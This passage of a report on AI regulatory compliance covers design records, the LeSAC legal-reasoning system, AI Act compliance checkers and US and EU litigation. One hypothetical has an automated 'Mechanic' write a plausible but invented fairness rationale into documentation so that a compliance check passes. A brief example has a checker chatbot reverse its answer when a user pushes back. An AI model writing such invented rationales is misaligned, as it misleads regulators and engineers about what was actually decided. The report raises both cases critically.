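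Horstmann and colleagues recruited all their participants through a freelance platform, so the sample may not represent ordinary employees. They advertised the study as being about privacy, and about half the developers they invited declined. Those who took part may care more about privacy than most developers, in which case typical practice is probably worse than the study found.

### The cost in hours

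The three pieces of work at the startup took about 42 hours. The workshop took another 12 hours (90 minutes for each of the eight participants), not counting Jarvers's preparation. This work led to progress on three of the 14 requirements, two of which were still incomplete.

Seven of the 15 people in Lai and colleagues' survey reported spending less than ten hours a month identifying their legal obligations, including those under the GDPR, and checking that they meet them. Some expected this time to rise by 20% to 49% once the AI Act fully applies, and others by at least 50%. At ten hours a month, the startup's three tasks would take one person more than four months. Current hours are probably low because most organisations have done little so far, so even a 50% increase may be an underestimate.

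Writing a good design record may also take less work than gathering the evidence for it. The useful entry for the CV-screening tool was only a few sentences long, but it depended on experienced recruiters judging 2,000 applications. When Lai and colleagues asked what prevented organisations from using data to check compliance, nine of the 15 respondents named cost and effort. Seven mentioned poor labelling, and seven said their data did not cover enough different groups of people. Respondents also struggled to get customers' consent to use realistic data. Simplifying the form would do little to solve these problems.

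AI can reduce the time it takes to describe a system, though its output needs checking. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten requirements engineers, in industries such as aerospace and medical devices, about tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. The tools produced drafts in minutes, but nine of the ten engineers complained that the tools gave no reasons for what they included or left out. One tool omitted a required pause without explanation, and some teams spent weeks checking the drafts. Today's models are much better, so an AI system could probably draw the startup's architecture diagrams in far less than eight hours. But if nobody wrote down why the team rejected an alternative, no model can recover those reasons from the finished code.

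### Several laws for one product

Other EU laws may make the AI Act harder for companies to handle. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with another 15 participants in September and October 2025, covering companies of various sizes and civil society organisations. They concluded that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, rather than with the Act itself.

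Even engineers who understand each law have to work out how the laws fit together. The bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with an existing German rule on risk management in banks. The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under several laws. BMW pointed out that the AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently, so the same data can fall into different legal categories.

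Documentation was also a common complaint. An interviewee at Jungheinrich, which makes forklifts, spoke of "20 or 50 required documents" and was more worried about keeping them up to date than about writing them. The head of a health technology company said that a startup in a high-risk field needs a regulatory officer from its first day. Some companies avoided high-risk systems altogether, even when they lost business as a result. Civil society organisations complained instead that hardly any of the documentation becomes public.

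The companies had an interest in lighter rules, and they offered opinions rather than measurements. N26's 90% figure could even be good news, because the bank would have to write only the remaining tenth if the authorities accepted one document for both purposes. The extra work comes from having to prove the same thing twice in different formats.

The July 2026 amendments should reduce some of this duplication for machinery and other products under Annex I, but not for a bank's credit-scoring system, which falls under Annex III.

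### Missing training or unsettled law

Engineers may find these duties hard because they lack legal training, or because the law is unclear even to lawyers. In Massey's studies, experts agreed with each other far more than students did about the same requirements under the same regulation, scoring 0.52 against 0.08 before any discussion. Only one of the three experts had a law degree, so their higher agreement probably came from experience with HIPAA, which an engineer can acquire, rather than from legal training. The three had also worked together on this kind of question before, which may have made them think alike.

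The students' mistakes are less conclusive. In the repeat study, their vote differed from the experts' final answers on 11 requirements, and the experts had initially disagreed about 12. All 11 differences could therefore have been on requirements that divided the experts too. In the first study the vote differed on 14, so at least two of the mistakes were on requirements that all three experts had judged the same way from the start. The published totals do not show how many more there were.

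People who apply the law for a living also disagree. In *To Report or Not Report Health Care Data Breaches*, American privacy officers decided whether they would report a breach in a series of HIPAA scenarios. In some scenarios, the answer depended on the officer's education, credentials and experience of reporting breaches. This points to both explanations, since training changed the officers' answers but did not lead them all to the same one.

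The balance probably depends on the age of the law. HIPAA's rule on unique user IDs is fairly clear to anyone who thinks through what happens to an old ID. Courts have not ruled on most of the AI Act's design requirements, and its harmonised standards are unfinished, so even an experienced lawyer could not tell the hiring company whether its 3-point limit on the difference between women and men is acceptable, or tell the startup with much confidence which data rules apply to a company that trains no models.

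If the problem is training, companies should teach engineers the particular law that governs their product and let them talk directly to a legal expert from the start of the design. A general course is unlikely to be enough, since Massey's students had already attended 75 minutes of lectures on compliance. Legal experts also need to learn enough about software to turn a principle into steps a developer can follow.

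If the problem is the law, training may do harm by making engineers confident in a reading that a court later rejects. The authorities then have to fix the problem with finished standards, worked examples for particular industries and one set of documents that several regulators accept. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest that worked examples might be more helpful than general legal text to companies that build on other firms' models.

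The developers understood how to produce the architecture diagrams and finished them in a day's work, but they did not expect to use them, and neither remedy would have changed that. Managers could make the record more useful to developers by asking for it while a team is choosing between designs, so that writing down the alternatives helps them decide.

Engineers can also record how they interpret unsettled law. The iTrust team could have written, "We take 'activity' to include failed attempts to create an account. Our privacy officer agreed on 4 May." If a regulator later disagreed, the team would know which assumption had changed and which parts of the software depended on it.

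## Software that helps engineers reason about the law

Engineers have to notice that an unsettled rule has more than one interpretation before they can record how they interpret it. Lu and colleagues designed LeSAC, a legal support system for autonomous vehicles, to help with both steps. Most of their 2022 workshop paper presents LeSAC, and the "third generation" passage is only one paragraph.

### Three readings of "driver"

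In 2015 the UK's Department for Transport concluded that companies could legally test driverless cars as long as the cars complied with road traffic law. Lu and colleagues ask what a developer should make of this. Some rules transfer easily. "The driver must stop at a red light" works just as well if the car is the driver. "The driver must not be drunk" has at least three readings:

| Who is the driver? | What the rule requires | What the engineer has to build |
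| --- | --- | --- |
| The car | Nothing, because a car is never drunk | Nothing |
| A person in the car with particular duties, such as taking over when asked | That person must stay sober, and faces the penalty for drinking | Nothing to detect drunkenness |
| The car, which also inherits the duty to keep the journey lawful | At least one passenger must be sober | A way to check the passengers |

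Treating the car as the driver fits the wording, but it defeats the purpose of the rule if a passenger may have to take over. Britain's 2024 Act has since adopted something close to the middle reading for cars with a user-in-charge, but an engineer in 2022 could not have relied on that.

### A company's lawyer instead of a judge

Other researchers had already built legal software for engineers. Smarter Privacy, a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, helped developers of smart electricity grids comply with data protection law. It treated the legal categories as settled and sorted new facts into them. Lu and colleagues compare this approach to that of a judge who agrees with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that a legal question has one right answer.

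Lu and colleagues modelled LeSAC on an in-house lawyer, who advises the company on every outcome it might face and prepares arguments that could defend its design in court. They chose this role because a self-driving car does not fit the law's distinction between people, who act, and objects, which people use.

LeSAC starts from a legal ontology, which is a structured description of categories, such as "driver" and "injury", and the relations between them. A companion paper, *An Argumentation-Based Legal Reasoning Approach for DL-Ontology* (Yu and Lu, 2022), explains that standard software for reasoning with ontologies reports an error and stops when it finds a contradiction. Lawyers have to keep reasoning when two rules conflict, so LeSAC turns the rules into arguments, finds the conflicts between them and works out which arguments survive.

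### The drunk passenger

In the main example, a self-driving car hits someone who may die without help. The only passenger is drunk. The designers have to decide whether the car should ask the passenger to get out and help, even though a drunk person might make the injuries worse or walk into traffic.

Lu and colleagues encoded nine legal rules for this case. The main conflict is between a rule requiring whoever causes an accident to move the injured person to safety and a rule against letting a drunk passenger leave the car.

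The formulas below shorten the paper's names. P is the passenger and V is the injured person. The symbol ⇒ marks a legal rule that a stronger argument can override, → marks a step with no exceptions, and ¬ means "not".

- α: CausedAccident(P), Injured(V) ⇒ MoveToSafety(P, V) → LeaveCar(P)
- β: Drunk(P) ⇒ ¬LeaveCar(P)

In words, α is "The passenger caused the accident and somebody is injured, so the passenger must move that person to safety. Nobody can do that from inside the car, so the passenger must leave it." β is "The passenger is drunk, so the passenger must not leave the car."

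One argument attacks another if it contradicts a step that is open to challenge. Argument α attacks β directly, because β uses an ordinary legal rule to conclude that the passenger must stay. The attack in the other direction takes an extra step, because α reaches "leave the car" through a step with no exceptions. The software has to reason backwards: if moving someone to safety means leaving the car, then staying in the car means not moving anyone to safety. This produces a longer version of β:

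- β+: Drunk(P) ⇒ ¬LeaveCar(P) → ¬MoveToSafety(P, V)

β+ attacks the rule in the middle of α. Lu and colleagues write only that α and β attack each other, but the companion paper lists all 22 arguments that follow from the encoding and the 20 attacks between them, including this one.

To settle the conflict, LeSAC uses a ranking of legal principles. Each legal rule rests on one principle. The duty to help rests on "Human lives should be protected as a priority", and the ban on leaving the car rests on the principle that AI products should not expose their users to extra risk. An attack fails if the attacking argument rests on a lower-ranked principle than its target:

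| Ranking | α's attack on β | β+'s attack on α | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving life above user safety | Succeeds | Fails | The passenger must leave the car and help |
| User safety above saving life | Fails | Succeeds | The passenger must stay in the car |

If the engineer ranked the two principles equally, both attacks would succeed. The software could then produce two incompatible answers, each defensible, but could not select between them.

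### The explanation it records

LeSAC also produces an explanation that a company could keep as part of its design record. It consists of the facts, the rules and the ranking behind the answer. With saving life ranked first, the recorded explanation amounts to this:

> The passenger caused the accident. Somebody is injured and needs emergency aid. Whoever causes an accident must move the injured person to safety and give the necessary aid. Saving life ranks above user safety.

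With the ranking reversed, it becomes:

> The passenger is drunk. A drunk passenger must not leave the car. A drunk person is not sober. User safety ranks above saving life.

This is much better than "we considered all applicable law" because someone who disagrees with the answer can point to the fact, rule or ranking they reject. If a court later interprets the duty to help differently, the company can also find the designs that relied on the earlier interpretation.

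But the first explanation leaves out the step from helping to leaving the car, although the paper's definition of an explanation includes every rule the argument used. An engineer has good reason to question that step, because the passenger could perhaps help from inside the car by talking to the emergency services, in which case the two rules might not conflict.

The explanation also gives no reason for the engineer's ranking of the principles, which decides the outcome in this example. Few people would put a user's safety above a stranger's life in the abstract. The choice is harder if the passenger can barely stand and an ambulance is two minutes away, but the ranking does not depend on such details. A reader of the record can see which principle the engineer put first, but not whether anyone with legal training agreed.

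### Compliance with the rules as encoded

LeSAC can also check a whole design. If none of the arguments attack each other, Lu and colleagues call the design "fully compliant with given laws", but the check covers only the rules and facts that somebody has entered.

The paper's example shows how much the software's conclusions depend on the encoding. It labels the passenger as the driver who caused the accident, although the car was driving itself. Under either ranking, the software concludes that the passenger loses their driving licence and faces criminal responsibility. The encoded facts also state that the passenger caused the injured person's death and that the injured person needs emergency aid. The software finds no conflict between these facts because the encoding has no rule that a dead person cannot need first aid.

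The example uses only one of the three readings of "driver", and switching to another takes more than changing a label. Suppose an engineer treats the car as the driver and records that it caused the accident. The same rules now require the car to move the injured person to safety, and therefore to leave the car. Because the car is not drunk, no argument contradicts this, and the check would find the design fully compliant. Lu and colleagues call revising legal categories "ontology repair", but here a person would have to notice the absurdity and make the repair.

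The encoding also misrepresents duties by turning "a driver must be sober" into a rule from which the software infers that a driver *is* sober. The software then builds an argument that the passenger, as the driver, cannot be drunk. The argument loses only because LeSAC ranks arguments from facts alone above arguments that use legal rules. In 2024 Yu and Lu added separate symbols for obligations and permissions, which lets the software distinguish what people must do from what they do. They left other questions of classification open, such as how the law should treat a robot that travels as a passenger.

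### Later versions, up to 2025

Most of the later work concerns cars that cross borders. *A Legal System to Modify Autonomous Vehicle Designs in Transnational Contexts* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes helping designers adapt an existing car to another country's law instead of building a new prototype.

In their 2025 paper on cross-border design, Yu and colleagues consider a British car adapted for the United States. They score each rule from 1, for something the law permits, to 4, for something it requires or prohibits. British law prohibits turning at a red light (4), while the American rules in the example allow it (1). The prohibition takes priority, so the car waits at red lights in America too. If both rules score 4, as with those on which side of the road to drive, the designer can give priority to the destination country's rule.

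These scores are easier to trace than a ranking of principles. That helps because Yu and colleagues intend the system for designers without legal training. But the scores measure how strictly a rule binds, not how much harm breaking it causes. In the example, Britain's rule on front number plates gets the same score as its rule on which side of the road to drive on.

*A Quantitative Legal Support System for Transnational Autonomous Vehicle Design* uses hand-assigned weights from 0 to 1 to compare British, French and Japanese rules. In its list of rules, France prohibits speed radar detectors (1) and Britain permits them (0.3). The software correctly gives more support to the French prohibition, but the researchers swap the two countries when they discuss the results, and suggest that a manufacturer might remove the detector before the car enters Britain. Under the listed rules, a car that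 followed this advice could have the detector switched on in France, where it is illegal, and off in Britain, where it is legal.

The evidence for this software comes from worked examples. Lu and colleagues encoded their test case to show that the system was feasible, but did not report a trial with engineers. The 2025 papers report no such trial either, and the paper on quantitative support leaves pilot deployments with manufacturers to future work. Massey's HIPAA studies suggest a way to test the software. Researchers could ask engineers to judge the same design requirements with and without it, then compare both sets of answers with those of experts.

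### The congruence problem

A tool like LeSAC can only be as good as the translation from legal text into formal rules. Westhofen and colleagues tried this translation on a larger scale with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company. They identified more than 160 German traffic rules relevant to highway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the remaining rules defined terms. They needed more than 600 terms and could not completely define nearly 60 of them, about half of which were vague legal concepts. This left 38% of the formalised rules incomplete.

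They also define the congruence problem precisely. Two people's readings of a rule are congruent if every term they share refers to the same set of things for both. If a lawyer counts trams as vehicles, the car's software must do the same. Westhofen and colleagues describe an engineer who trains a car's perception system on pictures that do not cover everything the lawyer means by "vehicle". The car might then keep too little distance from rail vehicles, even though its formal distance rule looks correct.

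The distance rule also shows what can be done about vague terms. It requires drivers, "generally", to leave enough space to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Convoys are an exception, and so is starting off after waiting in traffic, but nobody can list every exception in advance. The team therefore wrote the rule twice, once to identify behaviour that is certainly lawful and once to identify behaviour that is certainly a violation. Suppose three cars each follow too closely to stop in time:

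- One is travelling at 20 metres per second and is not in a convoy. This is certainly a violation.
- One is in a convoy, so the general rule does not apply. This is certainly lawful.
- One is pulling away from a queue at 5 metres per second. Because the violation test applies only above 10 metres per second, the car passes neither test, and a person has to judge.

This approach is more honest than forcing every case into "compliant" or "not compliant", and it gives engineers a practical goal. Westhofen and colleagues aim to ensure that whenever the software classifies a manoeuvre as lawful, a legal expert would agree, though they do not expect perfect agreement in every case. A car could then treat unclear cases as violations, though it would sometimes drive more cautiously than the law requires.

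The cross-border system contains a simple failure of congruence, because it encodes maximum speeds as required speeds. It treats the urban speed limits of 48 km/h in Britain, 50 in France and 40 in Japan as conflicting with one another, but a car that never exceeds 40 km/h in towns obeys all three. As with the hoist whose engineers misread "load", correct reasoning afterwards cannot fix the error.

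Such mistakes can arise at many points in car development. A lawyer explains the rule to a requirements engineer, who writes a specification for a programmer, and a tester then decides what counts as passing. Westhofen and colleagues recommend storing each person's definitions and linking them to the code, data and tests that depend on them. If a test car came too close to a tram, the team could trace the fault to the definition used for the training pictures. Such a design record would be particularly useful because it would help engineers during development as well as investigators afterwards.

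Westhofen and colleagues built test scenarios for only 26 of the rules and checked them in simulation with hand-written software. They also assumed that a car's sensors could recognise about half of the terms they used, an assumption that the car's developers would still have to justify.

### Twelve compliance checkers for the AI Act

Companies can already use simpler software to find out what the EU AI Act requires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 tools and studied 12 of them. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and the European Commission runs one of the others.

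Eight of the 12 tools are questionnaires, and in six of these the next question depends on the user's last answer. Two are chat assistants. The other two analyse material about the system, such as test results or documentation.

Tao and colleagues wrote six test scenarios to cover different parts of the Act: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They ran all six through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

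The study does not give an accuracy rate. Tao and colleagues did not set a definitive legal answer for every result, because the answer can depend on facts and exceptions that a short scenario leaves out. They did, however, find clear errors and disagreements:

- One chat assistant wrongly classed a system as prohibited when it ran on the language model GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-5 and the same prompt, it correctly classed the system as high-risk.
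- In one conversation, a checker called a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was right, but a user with a commercial interest could push a correct answer in the wrong direction just as easily.
- TÜV Risk Navigator asked whether a system performs "real-time biometric identification" and treated a yes as prohibited. TRAIL ML's checker asked about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to the Act. To get past the first question, a private company with a lawful system would have to answer it untruthfully.

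Both language models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes of the first kind. But a better model cannot correct a badly worded questionnaire or supply facts that the user left out. None of the 12 tools explicitly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent before reaching a conclusion.

The tools were better at classifying systems than at explaining what to do next. Ten of the 12 covered prohibited practices and the high-risk classification, but only five covered technical documentation. None of the six branching questionnaires, including the Commission's, covered any of Articles 9 to 15. The company with the CV-screening tool could learn from these questionnaires that its product is high-risk, but not what to write about its threshold. This is partly because some tools are meant only to classify systems.

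The average length of the reports ranged from 46 words for one questionnaire to 1,023 for another. In an average report, about 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is correct, because the law often depends on facts the tool doesn't have. But the reports hedged more about the spam filter (73% of sentences), which official guidance treats as posing little or no risk, than about CV screening (49%). The reports would be more useful if they stated the current answer, named the missing fact and explained how that fact could change the answer.

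Tao and colleagues also looked at 220 sentences with words such as "must" and "should", and found that 168 (76%) were not instructions a user could follow. That share falls to 15% if a plain statement of a legal duty also counts as actionable.

They conclude that companies should use the checkers for a first orientation and not as evidence of compliance. They also recommend that checker providers keep a dated version of the legal rules behind each result. After the July 2026 amendments, for example, a checker that still gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties could lead a company to rush its work for months unnecessarily.

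### The argument that automation is inevitable

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want software to go much further. They argue that AI systems are too complicated and change too often for people to keep them compliant by hand. A system may change before an assessor has finished reviewing it. Compliance is also expensive, and one estimate they cite puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. They conclude that automated compliance is inevitable.

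Marino and Lane's proposal has two parts. An "Inspector" continually checks the AI system against the law and identifies any violation precisely enough for software to fix it. A "Mechanic" then changes the system's code, data, model or documentation. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no violation. Marino and Lane want the repaired system to be ready for use without human testing, which would slow down the repair.

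Marino and Lane recognise that the Inspector could be wrong. They worry most about a false finding of compliance, because the Mechanic would then leave a harmful system alone. To avoid this, the Inspector would need complete and current information about the system, including reliable information from outside suppliers. They describe how to verify this information without direct access to it as an open problem.

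The argument is convincing for duties that software can measure. If the hiring agent's notes change every day, only software can rerun 2,000 test applications often enough to catch a growing gap between groups of applicants. The argument is much less convincing for duties that depend on an unsettled interpretation of the law. Automated checking is probably inevitable, but someone still has to decide what to check for, and measuring the gap every night doesn't help determine whether the law allows a gap of 3 percentage points.

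It is also hard to know when an Inspector is good enough. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that assess compliance, relies on legal experts to judge excerpts written to resemble technical documentation. The experts are instructed to study the AI Act for an hour first and to look up any machine learning terms they don't know. Expert judgement is a reasonable standard where the law is settled, but less so for most of the Act's design requirements.

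### Reasons nobody had

The Mechanic may edit documentation. This is harmless if it corrects a version number, but a design record is also supposed to explain why engineers made their choices, and software can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect anyone's actual reasons.

Suppose the company lowered the threshold of its CV-screening tool from 60 to 50 because a large customer complained that its shortlists were too short. Nobody wrote this down. A year later, the Inspector finds that the technical documentation does not explain the threshold. The Mechanic finds in the test results that the gap in rejection rates between qualified women and men is 10 percentage points at a threshold of 60 and 2 at 50, and adds: "We chose a threshold of 50 to reduce the difference in rejection rates between women and men." The Inspector now finds the documentation complete.

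The figures are correct, and a threshold of 50 is fairer. But the company never considered fairness, never set a limit on the gap and has no plan to monitor it. An official who reads the new sentence would think the company had done all three. The sentence could also mislead the company's own engineers. If another customer asked for shorter lists, the engineers would not know that the company had already changed the threshold once for commercial reasons and could easily do so again.

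Such an entry would be hard to detect from its wording. In AIReg-Bench, experts scored from 1 to 5 how far each excerpt resembled "credible and logically consistent technical documentation", and the invented sentence would probably score well. Tao and colleagues warn that outside auditors will have more trouble finding inaccuracies as software makes professional-looking compliance documents easier to produce. As an earlier example, they cite automated privacy policy generators, some of which produced policies that did not match what the apps did.

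LeSAC's explanations are less likely to contain invented reasons, because every part comes from a fact, rule or ranking that somebody entered. However, an engineer who has already decided to keep the passenger in the car could try both rankings and save the one that gives the preferred answer. The record would look the same as if the engineer had thought about the ranking first. Modelling the tool on a company's lawyer makes this tempting, since part of that lawyer's job is to defend choices the company has already made.

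Companies can reduce the risk by settling the ranking before they run the software, as the hiring company did when it set its 3-point limit before the test. Version control can show when each sentence entered the record and whether a person or a program wrote it. A language model could still save engineers a lot of time by drafting an entry from the messages they exchanged while making the choice. If there are no such messages, it should prompt the people who made the choice for their reasons. If they have left or cannot remember, the honest entry is "We did not record the reason for this threshold", followed by the new test's results and date.

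## Design records in court

Few companies would want an opposing lawyer to read aloud an honest entry such as "We did not record the reason for this threshold." In the United States, technology companies have gone to court to avoid writing some records, relying on the Constitution's limits on when a government can force anyone to speak. In the EU, a new liability law will soon help people injured by a product to obtain its maker's records.

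### California's duty to assess a design

California's legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. The Act required businesses to write a data protection impact assessment before offering an online service that people under 18 were likely to use. The GDPR uses the same name for its assessments, but California's also had to cover what children might see and whom they might meet online.

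The business then had to document any risk of "material detriment to children" and make a timed plan to reduce or remove it before children used the service. The state's attorney general could demand copies, which stayed confidential. The Act allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones. A business that had substantially complied with the assessment duties would get 90 days to correct a violation before facing penalties.

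NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2022. A district court blocked the whole Act before it took effect. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states kept the block on the assessment duty but lifted most of the rest. That ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), sets out the eight questions in the assessment and treats them differently:

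| What the business had to assess | How the court treated it |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful content, contact with harmful people, harmful conduct, exploitation, and targeted advertising | Mostly about what children might come across, so the duty regulated speech |
| Features that extend use, and the collection of sensitive data | Directly about design and data. The court left open whether a duty limited to these would survive |
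| Whether the service's algorithms could harm children | The court put this in neither group |

### Why the assessment counted as speech

The court reached its result in four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent. A business that must give its opinion on whether its design could harm children has to speak, even if only the government reads the result.
2. The duty also made businesses act as censors for the state. They had to decide which content was harmful, then plan how to protect children from it.
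3. Governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech, such as advertising. But these assessments went beyond any transaction and required opinions on controversial subjects, so the court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test.
4. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The court assumed that the interest was compelling but thought California had gentler options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, teaching families to use them and relying on existing criminal law.

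The court could rule on the duty as a whole, without examining how it affected particular companies, because every covered business had to answer the same questions about harmful content (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*).

California argued that the assessment was only incidental to its rules on children's data, and that businesses did not have to express any message. The court replied that the main effect of this provision was to make them speak, whatever the rest of the Act did. California also pointed out that the required plan concerned risks from "data management practices" and did not mention content. But the Act defined those risks through the eight questions, most of which concerned content.

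At the hearing, California suggested that a business could estimate what children would see without judging whether it was harmful. This was hard to defend in California's own example, where a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the service's profiling then brings up more on the subject. The business cannot tell whether this is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders is harmful. The court's answer is convincing here, but less convincing for questions a company can answer by measurement, such as whether autoplay keeps children watching longer.

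Scholars at Temple University's Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology defended the duty in a brief to the court. They argued that businesses already use such assessments widely and that striking down this duty would endanger others. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) counts 18 state consumer privacy laws that require assessments for some high-risk uses of data.

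The Ninth Circuit called the scholars' concern misguided. It contrasted the assessment with a regulation under California's general privacy law that requires large data businesses to report facts, such as how many people asked them to delete their data. This comparison was too selective, because the same privacy law also calls for risk assessments, which a company cannot complete just by reporting such facts. But the court accepted that a duty to measure and disclose certain types of risk "might not create a problem". It also suggested that California could have avoided referring to harmful content when defining the data practices and product designs it wanted businesses to disclose.

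A company with a video app could probably meet such a duty with an entry like this one, in which the figures are invented:

> Autoplay starts the next video after five seconds. In a test with 10,000 users aged 13 to 17, it increased average viewing from 48 to 61 minutes a day.

This entry is useful to a regulator, and the company does not have to decide which videos are bad for children.

### What is in force now

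The district court blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, and California appealed again. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted most of this second block too. The assessment duty was not part of that appeal and remains blocked. *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that many other provisions took effect on 3 April 2026. Businesses must now estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, and must set children's privacy settings to a high level by default.

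NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked and wants the district court to strike down the code permanently. But Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the code, points out in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the appeals court has twice lifted most of the lower court's orders. None of these rulings is final, because the courts have decided only what NetChoice is likely to prove.

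The five provisions restrict how businesses use children's data and ban some "dark patterns", which are interfaces designed to undermine users' choices. The Ninth Circuit kept them blocked because they were too vague. A "materially detrimental" effect on a child could mean financial exploitation or only lost sleep or hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users might be liable because of one child's reaction. The phrase "best interests of children" works in a custody case, where a judge studies a particular child, but gives little guidance to someone designing for every child.

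The rule on default settings uses the same phrase. A business may choose a less private default only if it can "demonstrate a compelling reason" that this is in the best interests of children. Of the code's provisions still in force, this rule comes closest to a duty to justify a design. The court did not rule on its wording, which may be open to the same objection. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that other states' design codes also contain terms the court found vague.

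### xAI's challenge to a factual disclosure

Since 1 January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Goodwin (2026) reports that the summary must cover 12 categories of information and that the law applies to systems released since January 2022. The categories include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

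xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the law takes its property by making its secrets worthless, compels it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries.

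On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The judge criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026), but wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

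xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Companies and governments were still filing briefs in the summer. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on which First Amendment test the judges choose, and that strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law:

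| Test | What the state has to show | Who has used or proposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed, for commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonable and not unduly burdensome | Supporters of AB 2013 |
| Intermediate, for other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, for AB 2013 |
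| Strict, for most other compelled speech | The law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest | The Ninth Circuit, for the children's assessments, and xAI, for AB 2013 |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, argues that the summaries are commercial speech and should face only the relaxed test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) makes a similar case for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Only a few companies control the facts about how generative AI works, so users cannot judge it without some disclosure.

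AB 2013 looks easier to defend than the children's assessment, because a developer can check whether its data include copyrighted books, whereas reasonable people disagree about what harms a child. However, this difference does not address xAI's complaint about trade secrets, since a list of datasets could be worth more to a rival than any opinion about their risks.

A duty to explain design choices, such as the one in Annex IV of the EU AI Act, would fall somewhere between a duty to report facts and a duty to give judgements. A company explaining why it chose a threshold of 50 is reporting a fact about what it thought at the time, while saying whether that threshold is fair requires a judgement. An American legislature seeking design records would probably be safer asking what a company tested, what it found and which alternatives it rejected. Neither California case settles whether such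 a duty would survive a court challenge.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, except free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A maker can be liable even if it was careful, because liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires.

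The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A rejected job applicant who has lost only a salary therefore cannot claim under it against the maker of the CV-screening tool. A patient could claim against the maker of the head-scan software if it missed a bleed and the delay caused an injury.

The patient must still prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult because, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains, manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them. The Directive therefore lets claimants request the manufacturer's records once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.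 The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form. The manufacturer can also request the claimant's evidence.

The Directive also contains presumptions that reduce what the claimant has to prove:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
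| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

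The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, claimants may be able to use them as mandatory safety rules. If the head-scan software was less accurate than the Act required, the patient would have a strong argument that the court should presume a defect. A missing explanation in the technical documentation would be a weaker basis for that presumption, because a court might decide that the documentation duty was not meant to prevent brain injuries.

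### Two recorded trade-offs

Suppose the head-scan software gives each scan a score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. The design record, with invented figures, reads:

> On 1,000 scans with bleeds, a threshold of 70 flagged 930 and a threshold of 60 flagged 965. We chose 70 because two hospitals complained about false alarms at 60.

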